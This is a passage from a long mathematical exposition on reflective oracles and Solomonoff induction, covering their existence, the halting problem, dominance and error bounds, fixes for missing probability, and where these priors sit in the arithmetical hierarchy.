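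A hierarchy of oracles avoids the contradiction, but no machine in it can, in general, predict others at its own level. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano note that a halting oracle wouldn't help the players of Matching Pennies, because it would let a machine predict an ordinary program but not, in general, another machine with the same oracle. If one player had a higher oracle than the other, it could predict its opponent, but the opponent couldn't predict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) treats this as a central problem for learning among several agents, since each agent's forecast has to allow for the others' forecasts about it.

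### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

To make mutual prediction possible, an oracle has to cover the machines that use it, so we have to weaken its answers instead. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) first considers an oracle that reports whether a machine outputs 0 or 1 and may give either answer if the machine loops. This still leads to contradiction, because a machine can obtain its own source code through a standard technique called quining, ask the oracle for its own output, and return the opposite. The machine always halts, so the oracle has to report its output correctly, but either answer would be wrong.

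A reflective oracle has a different freedom. Its users are probabilistic machines, which can flip coins as well as query the oracle. A question to the oracle O consists of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult O. For machines that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every M and p:

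- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O(M, p) is 1 with certainty;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O(M, p) is 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way and may choose at random. Calls are independent, even when the question is the same.

Let M be the machine that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer, 1 − O(M, 0.5). Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, and M would always output 1. So q must be 0.5. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer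 randomly.

The correct answer to M's question is no, because 0.5 isn't greater than 0.5, but the oracle gives that answer only half the time. If we required it to be right even at the threshold, it would always answer no, M would always output 1, and the contradiction would return.

The probability the oracle needs depends on the machine. If a machine queries the oracle about itself with threshold 0.3 and outputs the opposite of the answer, it has to output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.7. Another machine could make the query twice with threshold 0.5 and output 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, this machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − q)², which has to equal 0.5, so q is the irrational number 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

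Sometimes there is more than one solution. If a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5 and then outputs the answer, the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or give each answer half the time. There are therefore many reflective oracles, which can give different answers about the same machine, whereas there is only one halting oracle.

### Why reflective oracles exist

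The examples treat one machine at a time, but an oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all machines at once, and each machine's behaviour may depend on the oracle's answers about many others. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Two infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1 describe a candidate oracle. The first gives, for each question, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each machine, a supposed probability that the machine outputs 1. A machine partway through its run counts as a separate machine, so the second list includes an entry for every stage of every run.

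They then define a rule for correcting both lists. If a machine's supposed probability is above the threshold in a question, the corrected answer is 1. If it is below the threshold, the corrected answer is 0, and if the two are equal, any probability of answering 1 is acceptable. The rule corrects a machine's supposed probability using the supposed probabilities of its possible next states. A deterministic step gives the value for the next state, a coin flip gives the average for the two possible next states, and an oracle query gives an average weighted by the probability of each answer. A machine that has halted gets its actual output.

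A pair of lists that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions to prove that such a pair exists. The theorem applies to rules that may allow several results for the same input, provided that each input's set of allowed results is non-empty, closed and convex (it contains everything between any two of its members). It also requires that whenever a sequence of inputs and a sequence of their allowed results both converge, the limiting result is allowed for the limiting input.

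The machine that does the opposite of the oracle's answer shows why the freedom at the threshold matters. Consider a graph of the corrected probability of the answer 1 against the original probability q. When q is below 0.5, the machine mostly outputs 1, so the corrected probability is 1, and when q is above 0.5, it is 0. If the rule allowed only one value at q = 0.5, either 0 or 1, the graph would jump over the diagonal, where the corrected and original probabilities are equal. Because the rule allows every value there, the graph has a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal where both probabilities are 0.5.

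John Nash used a fixed-point theorem to show that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Fallenstein and colleagues build a game for certain finite sets of questions whose equilibria give the oracle's answer probabilities. Conversely, players who choose by consulting a reflective oracle play an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for example, each plays heads with probability 0.5.

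ZFC proves that at least one reflective oracle exists, so adding a name for one to ZFC can't create a contradiction that wasn't already there.

The proof gives no way of finding such an oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed one that is limit computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall that the oracle's answers had seemed as though they might not even be definable in arithmetic. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's algorithm lists all possible questions. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k questions a probability of answering 1, using only multiples of 2^(−k). It then runs the machines in those questions for at most k steps and checks whether the outputs so far conflict with the assigned answers. If not, it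 refines the probabilities slightly and adds the next question. If every refinement leads to a conflict, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

This search never runs out of options, because some reflective oracle exists and its probabilities, suitably rounded, pass every check. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm returns to it only finitely often, and its choices there eventually stop changing. The probabilities it settles on converge to a reflective oracle. As with the predictions of Solomonoff induction, nothing in the run shows when the last revision has happened.

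### What a reflective oracle leaves out about halting

The definition above covers only machines that are certain to halt. For other machines, Leike and colleagues keep the first condition and change the second, so that the oracle must answer 0 with certainty if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. Between 0.3 and 0.8, it may answer as though the 0.5 probability of running forever belonged to either output. Wyeth and colleagues require it to pick a single cutoff in this range and to randomize only at that cutoff.

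We can try to use a reflective oracle to find out whether an ordinary program halts. We can write a machine that runs the program and outputs 1 if it halts, then ask the oracle whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5. If the program halts, the oracle must answer 1. If it runs forever, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose at random. An answer of 0 therefore proves that the program never halts. But a reflective oracle could answer 1 for every program that runs forever, so we can't tell from an answer of 1 whether the program halts.

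Leike and colleagues show that no cleverer method works in general. Suppose some machine T, given any program and any reflective oracle, could correctly decide whether the program halts more than half the time. Let O be their limit-computable oracle. Asking O which verdict T is more likely to reach would then give the correct answer with certainty. Using these answers, a machine could calculate O's probabilities as closely as it needed, because whether a converging estimate will ever again move by more than a given amount is a halting question. We could then build a machine that calculates O's answer about the machine itself, without asking O for it, and does the opposite. Its output would not be random, so O would have to answer with certainty, which would lead to the same contradiction as for D.

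Their result rules out a single method that works with every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles do solve the halting problem. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a machine never outputs anything, a reflective oracle may fill in its missing probabilities in any way, including with the correct answers to all halting questions. By the argument just given, however, an oracle that does this can't be limit computable.

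So an oracle can answer questions about programs that call it, but only if it answers some questions at random. H1 is better for deciding whether programs halt. But no oracle on the ladder can answer questions about programs that call it, so a reflective oracle is more useful for predictors and agents that face others as powerful as themselves.

### Where a halting oracle really is inconsistent

The arguments so far use classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. In one branch of mathematics, even a halting oracle for ordinary programs leads to contradiction.

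Intuitionistic arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but a weaker logic. Asserting "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, and asserting that there is a number with some property requires a way to find one. "A or not A" is therefore not a general law. Some constructive mathematicians add an axiom called Church's thesis, under which every function from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable. Yamada (2020), in *Game semantics of Martin-Löf type theory, part III*, distinguishes it from the better-known Church–Turing thesis, which concerns what we informally mean by "computable" and does not rule out uncomputable functions. In arithmetic, the axiom is that if for every n there is an m related to n in a given way, then some program computes such an m from n.

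With this axiom, intuitionistic arithmetic refutes the statement that every program either halts on its own text or does not. Suppose the statement is true. Then for every program e there is a number m that is 1 if e halts on its own text and 0 if it does not. By Church's thesis, some program computes m from e. From this halting checker we can build the program q, which halts on its own text exactly when it doesn't. This is a contradiction even in intuitionistic logic, so the statement is false.

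A halting oracle outputs 1 for every program that halts and 0 for every program that doesn't. Intuitionistic arithmetic proves that any number either equals 1 or doesn't, so with the oracle it also proves that every program either halts or doesn't. In intuitionistic arithmetic, Church's thesis implies that this statement is false, so adding a halting oracle to intuitionistic arithmetic with Church's thesis leads to a contradiction.

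A classical mathematician accepts nearly all of this proof, including that every program has a correct answer and that no program computes all the answers. But they reject Church's thesis, which takes us from the existence of the answers to a program that finds them. *Commutative algebra* (2016) mentions a shorter objection to Church's thesis, which is that there are more functions on the whole numbers than programs, so some functions are uncomputable. Adding Church's thesis to classical set theory makes the theory inconsistent even without an oracle, because, as *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) explains, set theory already proves that the halting function exists. Constructive theories can generally include Church's thesis without becoming inconsistent, because they can define the relation between programs and correct answers without proving that every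 program has a correct answer.

The refutation is also weaker than it sounds. On the intuitionistic reading, the claim that every program either halts or runs forever amounts to having a method for deciding every case, and classical mathematicians agree that no program can do that. Refuting the claim doesn't produce a program that neither halts nor runs forever, which intuitionistic logic rules out. So the critics of Solomonoff induction do get an inconsistent halting oracle in this system, but only because the system excludes every uncomputable function from the start.

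According to *Commutative algebra*, the Russian school of constructive mathematics takes Church's thesis as a fundamental axiom, while Errett Bishop's school neither assumes nor denies it. Bishop's mathematics is compatible with classical mathematics, so it can't refute the existence of a halting oracle unless classical mathematics is inconsistent.

A theory can also remain constructive and let halting questions have definite answers. *A simple computational interpretation of set theory* (2010) interprets statements of constructive set theory using programs that supply the evidence for them. It observes that even weak forms of Church's thesis force "literal acceptance of the indeterminacy of the halting problem". But if the programs that supply the evidence can solve the halting problem, the result is a consistent theory in which every ordinary program either halts or does not. If those programs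 have exactly the power of H1, "every function is computable" becomes "every function is computable with H1", and the same short proof refutes the statement that every machine using H1 either halts or does not.

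## Is Solomonoff induction well defined if nobody has an oracle?

The definition of M doesn't mention an oracle. M(x) is the sum of the weights of all the ordinary programs that print something beginning with x, and each program either does so or doesn't, whether or not anyone can tell. However, some infinite sums have no value, so one still has to prove that M(x) exists.

### M(x) as the limit of a rising sequence

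The staged procedure for approximating M(x) gives a fraction at every stage, and these fractions never decrease. They never exceed 1 because no sequence of coin tosses can begin with two different minimal programs for x, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to at most 1.

M(x) is the limit of the estimates. This limit exists by the monotone convergence theorem, which says that every rising sequence of real numbers with an upper bound has a limit. The proof assumes that the real numbers have no gaps, so there is a number at the boundary between the fractions that some estimate exceeds and those that no estimate exceeds. It also assumes that every fraction is of one kind or the other, which is a case of "A or not A". It doesn't assume that anyone can tell which kind a given fraction is.

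A computable rising sequence can have an uncomputable limit. Ernst Specker constructed the first example in 1949. Another is the running total that grows by 2^(−n) when program n halts. That total still approaches a definite number, because each program either halts or doesn't.

M(x) is a number of the same kind. In the example with four programs, M(01) is 3/8 exactly when program 0 never prints 01, so anyone who learned the value would also learn whether program 0 ever prints 01. The facts about programs determine M(x), even if nobody has discovered them.

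In its general form, the monotone convergence theorem is equivalent over RCA0 to ACA0, the system in which every set has a halting set. But defining M requires only the ordinary halting set. For any sequence x and fraction r, we can write a program that calculates the estimates of M(x) and halts if one exceeds r. The halting set therefore determines which fractions lie below M(x), and these determine M(x). The definition needs the halting set to exist, which standard mathematics proves, but it doesn't need a device that answers questions about the set.

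We can even state the definition in PA, which has no sets, by letting "M(x) > r" abbreviate "there is a stage at which the estimate of M(x) exceeds r". As with the name H for the halting set, any contradiction that PA could derive using this abbreviation, it could also derive without it. The machine D, which does the opposite of what an oracle predicts, doesn't produce a contradiction either, because the programs in the sum are ordinary programs, which can't look up M. So in classical mathematics, the charge that the definition contradicts itself fails.

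### What a constructivist can object to

Bridges (2026), in *Monotone convergence theorems equivalent to Markov’s principle*, says it is well known that the monotone convergence theorem is constructively equivalent to the limited principle of omniscience, or LPO. LPO is the statement that in any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, either every term is 0 or some term is 1. Suppose we run a program and write a 0 for each step while it is running and a 1 for each step once it has halted. LPO then implies that the program either runs forever or halts, which a constructivist can't assert for every program without a method for solving the halting problem.

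Constructivists of Bishop's school therefore don't accept the proof that M(x) is a real number. The Russian school takes every function on the whole numbers to be computable, so a real number must come with a program that calculates it to any accuracy. No program does this for all the values of M, so in this school one can refute the claim that M(x) is a real number for every x.

A constructivist can keep the estimates and treat M(x) as known only from below. Asserting that M(x) exceeds r then means having a stage at which the estimate exceeds r, and the constructivist never has to withdraw that assertion. In the four-program example, 3/8 remains a lower bound on M(01) whatever program 0 goes on to do. The predictions are harder to keep because they are quotients of values of M, so their estimates can fall as well as rise. But the property behind the main theorem about M compares lower bounds,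 so a constructivist can keep a version of it.

### Dominance

This property is dominance. For every computable probability measure μ, there is a constant w greater than 0 such that

M(x) ≥ w μ(x)

for every finite sequence x. The constant may depend on μ but not on x.

To see why, suppose that μ describes a biased coin that gives 1 three-quarters of the time. A machine can turn fair coin tosses into a sequence with this distribution. It reads the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It prints a 1 once the digits read so far guarantee that the number is below 3/4, or a 0 once they guarantee that it is above 3/4. To choose the second bit, it divides the part containing the number in the same proportions, and so on. It gets stuck only if the number falls exactly on a dividing point, which has probability 0. The method works for any computable μ, because a program can calculate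 the dividing points as accurately as needed. The probability that the machine's output begins with a finite string x is μ(x).

The universal machine can imitate this machine after reading a fixed prefix. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest prefix that works. Apart from a constant that depends on technical choices, K is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of its shortest description as a program. Fair coin tosses begin with the prefix with probability 2^(−K), and when they do, the output begins with x with probability μ(x). Since M(x) is the total probability that the output begins with x,

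M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x).

If K is 20, M gives every sequence at least about a millionth of the probability that μ gives it, however long the sequence is.

Levin proved more generally that M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, with a constant of about 2^(−K), and *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) restates this result. M itself belongs to this class. Sterkenburg explains that we can also write M as a weighted sum of all the semimeasures in the class. Dominance follows because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them.

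### From dominance to the error bound

The argument is simplest when a program of K bits prints the data with no randomness. The true distribution then gives probability 1 to every initial piece x of the data, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K), however long x is. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that M gives to each bit of x, given the bits before it. Whenever M gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, this product falls by at least half. The product starts at 1 and never drops below 2^(−K), so this can happen at most K times in the whole infinite sequence.

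*Universal Learning*, a set of lecture slides, uses this argument to bound the total squared error. If M assigns probability a to the actual next bit, the squared error is (1 − a)², which is at most −½ ln a. These logarithmic terms add up to −½ ln M(x) over the whole sequence x. Since M(x) is at least 2^(−K), the total squared error is at most (K ln 2)/2.

The same bound holds on average when the data are random. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a derivation along the following lines. Suppose that at some step the true probability of a 1 is y and the predicted probability is z. The relative entropy at that step is

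h = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

This is the expected value, over the two possible bits, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. By a standard inequality, 2(y − z)² is at most h. M may give the bit 0 a probability less than 1 − z, but this only increases the expected logarithm, so the inequality still holds.

We now add up the logarithms for all the steps. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and the step-by-step probabilities multiply to μ(x) and M(x), so the total is

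ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K ln 2,

by dominance. This is true for every x, so the expected total is also at most K ln 2. The squared errors are at most half the relative entropies, and therefore

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K.

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the length of the data. For a distribution with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347. Each prediction that is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 34,700, out of infinitely many. With probability 1 the total is finite, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

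This proof that the predictions are good doesn't use an oracle. It compares M with μ by means of a prefix, multiplies probabilities and applies an inequality about logarithms. An oracle would help someone find out what the predictions are, but the bound holds even if nobody knows μ, K or any value of M.

Dominance also gives a guarantee without any assumption about where the data come from. Let a predictor's loss be −log₂ a when it gives the actual next bit probability a, so that confident mistakes produce large losses. Sterkenburg's version of the argument shows that on every sequence, M's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. With the weights above, the constant is that predictor's K.

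### Betting with missing probability

The other objection, that M violates the axioms of probability, is correct. The violation occurs at every step, because for every string x the universal machine has programs that print x and then nothing more.

The usual argument that this is irrational concerns betting. Suppose you would buy or sell a bet on any event for its payout times your degree of belief in the event. In the last row of the earlier table, the next bit has probability 2/7 of being 0 and 1/7 of being 1. You would then sell for $2 a ticket that pays $7 if the next bit is 0, and for $1 a ticket that pays $7 if it is 1. Someone who buys both gives you $3. If another bit is certain to come, you will owe $7 whichever bit it is, and so lose $4. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many take exposure to one as a sign of incoherent beliefs.

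The argument assumes that another bit is certain to come and that you would buy and sell at the same price. One can question both assumptions. The 4/7 that M gives to neither bit is the weight of program 0, which has printed 01 and will never print more. If the data come from program 0, no ticket pays and you keep the $3. You could also treat M's values as only the highest prices at which you would buy, and sell the ticket on 0 only for $6 or more, because the probability of 0 might be as high as 6/7. No set of bets at these prices guarantees a loss.

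Even someone who accepts both assumptions can expect to lose only a limited amount if the data come from a computable distribution. If M's probabilities for the two bits add up to S at some step, selling a $1 ticket on each bit loses 1 − S dollars. This is at most −ln S, which is at most the expected logarithm in the error bound at that step. Those logarithms have an expected total of at most K ln 2, so with K = 1,000, a bettor who sells both tickets at every step forever expects to lose at most about $693. The missing probability, 1 − S, also shrinks to zero, because M's predictions for the two bits converge to the true probabilities, which add up to 1.

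The violation is unavoidable given M's other properties. Suppose M lost no probability at any step. Then M(0) and M(1) would add up to exactly 1, so the rising estimates of M(1) would give falling upper limits on M(0). A program could compute M(0) to any precision by waiting for its lower and upper limits to get close enough, and the same would work for longer sequences, so M would be computable. But no computable measure can dominate all the others. Given any computable predictor, a program can print a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives probability 1/2 or less, and the predictor then does badly on that sequence forever. So no prior can satisfy the axioms exactly, be approximable from below, and dominate every computable measure. Any repair of M has to give up one of these properties or change what counts as an outcome.

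### Dividing out the gap

The simplest repair, which Solomonoff himself proposed, is to normalise the predictions by dividing them by their sum. The predictions of 2/7 and 1/7 become 2/3 and 1/3. In general, after the data x, the normalised probability of the bit b is

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)),

and multiplying these probabilities step by step gives an ordinary probability measure. Hutter points out that it gives every sequence at least as much probability as M does. Dominance therefore carries over, and so does the error bound.

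Normalised predictions also allow a bound on wrong guesses. Suppose that a predictor has to guess each bit, choosing 0 or 1 at random with its own predicted probabilities, and that a predictor that knows μ expects to make E wrong guesses. Hutter shows that the normalised version of M expects fewer than

E + H + √(2EH),

where H, the total relative entropy, is less than K ln 2 plus a constant. If K is 1,000 and the informed predictor expects a million mistakes, then, ignoring the constant, this allows about 38,000 more, or slightly under 4 per cent. If the informed predictor makes no mistakes, the universal one expects to make at most about 693.

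However, no program can approximate the normalised measure from below. Hutter thinks this matters little, because the predictions obtained from M can't be approximated from below either. Sterkenburg is less favourable, because once we settle for a measure that is only limit computable, it is unclear why we should prefer this one to a mixture of all limit-computable measures. There are also several ways to distribute the missing probability, and in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) see none as canonical.

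### Letting the sequence end

We can instead keep M's values and add a third outcome, "the sequence ends here". In the example, this outcome gets the missing 4/7. A ticket that pays $7 if the sequence ends then costs $4, so the three tickets together cost $7 and there is no Dutch book.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty sequence probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure on the finite and infinite sequences together. The semimeasure's value at a finite sequence x is the probability that a sequence drawn from this measure begins with x, whether or not it later ends. The probability that the drawn sequence is exactly x is the semimeasure's value at x minus the sum of its values at the one-symbol extensions of x. In one of their examples, a semimeasure gives every non-empty sequence half the probability that a fair coin would. The corresponding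 measure gives probability 1/2 to the empty sequence and distributes the other half among infinite sequences as a fair coin would.

This settles the mathematical question but not what the ending of a sequence means. Earlier work on agents that choose actions and receive rewards interpreted it as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose treating it as ignorance instead. M then stands for a set of probability measures, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among continuations of the data. An agent that evaluates an action by the worst measure in the set gets the same result as under the death interpretation when rewards are never negative and can be 0, because the worst continuation then gives zero reward.

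The two interpretations can lead to different choices when the lowest reward is above 0. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each step. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If termination is death, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3, so action 1 is better. If the missing probability is ignorance and the agent assumes the worst continuation, it still receives 1 per step, so always choosing action 2 has a value of 4/3 and is better. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

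Sterkenburg also has doubts about the added outcome. The theory's claim to be universal rests partly on the idea that we can encode any prediction problem as a sequence of bits. If we need to predict the end of the data, we could encode that in the bits too, and it is unclear why it should instead show up as missing probability.

### Leaving out the programs that fall silent

Another option is to build the prior from computable probability measures alone. There are only as many of these as there are programs, so we can list them as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, give each a positive weight, let the weights add up to 1, and define the prior of x as

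w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

A weighted average of probability measures is a probability measure, so no probability is lost. The prior dominates every measure in the list, which is the only property the proof of the error bound uses. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives the argument for a general mixture, with ln(1/w) in place of K ln 2, where w is the weight of the true measure.

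Solomonoff's 1964 paper already included this mixture and noted that it is uncomputable. Making the list is difficult because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can determine which programs compute probability measures, so nobody can filter out the ones that lose probability. In the four-program example, the version of program 0 that prints 01 and then stops printing affects M's first two predictions and drops out only after that. The new mixture has to exclude it from the start, which requires knowing how the program's whole infinite run turns out, and that is harder to determine than whether a program halts.

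This mixture exists just as M does, since standard mathematics provides both the set of programs that compute measures and the halting set. Sterkenburg finds the mixture more straightforward than M if we no longer require computability. It yields real probabilities, and assuming that a computable measure generates the data seems more natural to him than assuming that a semimeasure does. Anyone who regards the axioms of probability as binding can therefore have a universal prior that satisfies them. M's advantage is that a program can approximate it from below.

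### Must the ideal know every theorem?

Another complaint is that the axioms of probability give every logical truth probability 1, so a coherent reasoner apparently has to know every theorem, which nobody does. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Let F be a program that searches for a counterexample and, if it finds one, prints x, the data observed so far. F belongs in the sum for M(x), the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to x, only if the theorem is false. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so we now know that F contributes nothing. F also contributed nothing in 1964, when the theorem was still an open problem. Anyone who used the exact value of M(x) that year would have been relying on a fact that no mathematician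 could yet prove.

Anyone who had the exact value of M(x) could have used it to settle the theorem, just as anyone who knew the limit of the running total could work out whether program 4 halts. They would calculate estimates of M(x) until the gap between the estimate and the exact value was smaller than F's weight, then check whether F had printed x.

Programs can also search for things other than counterexamples. A program that searches for a proof of some statement in ZFC, and prints x if it finds one, belongs in the sum exactly when the statement is a theorem of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC stays out of the sum, but ZFC can't prove its own consistency. So M depends on more than the theorems of any one system. But M(x) need not settle problems like the twin prime conjecture, because it depends only on which programs print x, and a halting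 oracle can determine that.

M gives probabilities only to sequences of bits, so it gives none to Fermat's last theorem, but its predictions still depend on the theorem because they would be different if it were false. This dependence doesn't create a contradiction. The facts about which programs print x are consistent with one another, and a prior that reflects all of them is consistent too. Any Bayesian, not just one using Solomonoff induction, has to know what each hypothesis implies about the data, and working that out can be as hard as proving a theorem.

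The complaint is stronger against the claim that M is a complete account of rational belief. In 1990, a number theorist might have been 90 per cent confident of Fermat's last theorem and wondered whether the evidence then available made that reasonable. M can't be used to answer this question, because its exact values already depend on whether the theorem is true.

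## How strong an oracle would running it take?

M is well defined, but no ordinary computer can calculate its values as accurately as we like. The commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue was right that the prior is as uncomputable as the halting problem. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate M(x) to any desired accuracy, and anyone who could calculate M that accurately could solve the halting problem.

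### From a halting oracle to M

Because the halting set determines which fractions lie below M(x), a machine with a halting oracle can test whether M(x) exceeds 1/2, then test 3/4 if it does or 1/4 if it doesn't, and so on. Each test halves the range in which M(x) can lie, so 20 tests locate it to within a millionth. In the example with four programs, where M(01) is either 3/8 or 7/8, the first test shows which value is correct.

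A prediction is a quotient, M(xb)/M(x), and approximating it takes more questions because M(x) can be very small. M(x) is never 0, since some program prints any given finite sequence, so the staged procedure eventually finds a positive lower bound c on M(x). If the machine computes M(xb) and M(x) to within δ, their quotient is off by at most 2δ/c. For example, when c is 2^(−100), 111 questions about each value are enough to compute the prediction to within a thousandth.

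Every prediction thus takes a finite number of questions. An infinite-time machine could answer them itself.

### From M to a halting oracle

For the converse, we locate the answer to each halting question in M. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let ν be the semimeasure that gives the string of e zeros followed by a one probability 2^(−(e+1)) if program e halts, and 0 if it doesn't. For example, the string 1 has probability 1/2 if program 0 halts, 01 has probability 1/4 if program 1 halts, and so on. A string of n zeros gets the sum of the probabilities of the strings in this list that begin with it, and all other strings get 0.

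A program can approximate ν from below by running all the programs in parallel and adding 2^(−(e+1)) when program e halts. So ν is one of the semimeasures in the weighted sum that makes up M. In terms of the universal machine, there is a prefix of some length K that makes the machine read e zeros and a one, run program e, and print those zeros and the one if program e halts. This input has K + e + 1 bits. If program e halts, it therefore adds

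2^(−K) × 2^(−(e+1))

to M's value for the string. Call this amount e's share.

Suppose we know M's value for the string of e zeros and a one. We run the staged procedure until its estimate differs from that value by less than program e's share, which happens after finitely many stages. If the estimate includes that share, program e has halted. If not, program e never will, because adding its share would push the estimate above the true value. We used the same reasoning to tell from the limit of a running total whether program 4 halts.

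If K is 10 and e is 5, the share is 2^(−16), or about 1/65,500. An approximate value of M is good enough if its error is at most a quarter of the share. We then wait until the estimate is less than half a share below the approximate value, so it is less than a whole share below the true value.

Someone who could obtain all of M's predictions to any accuracy could also decide which programs halt. M gives the empty sequence probability 1, so its value for any string is the product of the probabilities it gives to each bit in turn. Running Solomonoff induction therefore takes H1, the ordinary halting oracle, and nothing stronger.

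### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some variants of M need a stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, classified them using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts sets of numbers by the form of the statements that define them. The simplest forms are Sigma-1, such as "program e halts", and Pi-1, such as "program e never halts". A Sigma-2 statement begins "there is a k such that for every m", and a Pi-2 statement begins "for every k there is an m such that". The twin prime conjecture is a Pi-2 statement because it says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. Statements at higher levels switch between "there is" and "for every" more times.

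A set is Sigma-n if a Sigma-n statement defines membership in it, Pi-n if a Pi-n statement does, and Delta-n if it is both. The logician Emil Post proved that these levels match the ladder of oracles. An ordinary program can decide membership in any Delta-1 set, a machine with H1 in any Delta-2 set, and a machine with H2 in any Delta-3 set.

Leike and Hutter extend the classification to a real-valued function f by considering the set of all pairs of a string x and a fraction q for which f(x) is greater than q. The function is computable if this set is Delta-1, lower semicomputable if it is Sigma-1, and limit computable if it is Delta-2. In the Sigma-1 case, a program can confirm that f(x) exceeds q whenever it does. They obtain the following results.

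| Prior | Probability of x | Probability of what follows x |
|---|---|---|
| M | Sigma-1, not Delta-1 | Delta-2, neither Sigma-1 nor Pi-1 |
| M, normalised | Delta-2, neither Sigma-1 nor Pi-1 | Delta-2, neither Sigma-1 nor Pi-1 |
| Measure mixture | Pi-2, not Delta-2 | Delta-3, neither Sigma-2 nor Pi-2 |
| Measure mixture, normalised | Delta-3, neither Sigma-2 nor Pi-2 | Delta-3, neither Sigma-2 nor Pi-2 |

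The measure mixture gives x the probability that the universal machine, fed with coin tosses, prints an infinite sequence beginning with x. It leaves out programs that eventually stop printing. The mixture of all computable measures also leaves these out, but the two mixtures differ. The probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to that of x, and normalising only multiplies every value by a constant so that the empty sequence gets probability 1.

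The measure mixture is harder to calculate than M because it depends on whether programs keep producing output forever. The sum of M's values over all strings that extend x by n bits never rises as n grows, and its limit is the measure mixture's value at x. The statement that this limit is at least q has the Pi-2 form, because it is true exactly when, for every n and every fraction r below q, there is a stage at which the estimate of the sum from below exceeds r.

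For some universal machines, no simpler description is possible. Leike and Hutter prove this by building a machine that has a program for each number n. The program runs when the input begins with n + 1 ones and a zero. It prints those bits and then runs a series of searches, printing another 0 each time one succeeds. One of these programs could search for larger and larger twin primes, for instance. On inputs that begin with 00, the machine simulates an ordinary universal machine, and on inputs that begin with 01, it does the same but swaps the 0s and 1s in the output.

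Because of the swap, the imitated programs contribute equally to the string of n + 1 ones and a zero and to the string of n + 1 zeros and a one. The measure mixture's values for these two strings therefore differ by 2^(−(n+2)) if the special program prints forever, and are equal if it doesn't. Anyone who could calculate both values accurately enough could tell which of these programs print forever. A halting oracle isn't strong enough for that, but H2 and the oracle Turing described in 1939 are.

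The strength of the oracle needed therefore depends on how M is repaired. Normalising M removes the missing probability, and H1 is still enough to calculate the predictions. Excluding the silent programs from the start can require H2.

### Why the predictions are not semicomputable

The obvious way to approximate M's predictions gives estimates that can fall as well as rise. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no method of approximating them gives estimates that only rise. Sterkenburg later found a much shorter proof.

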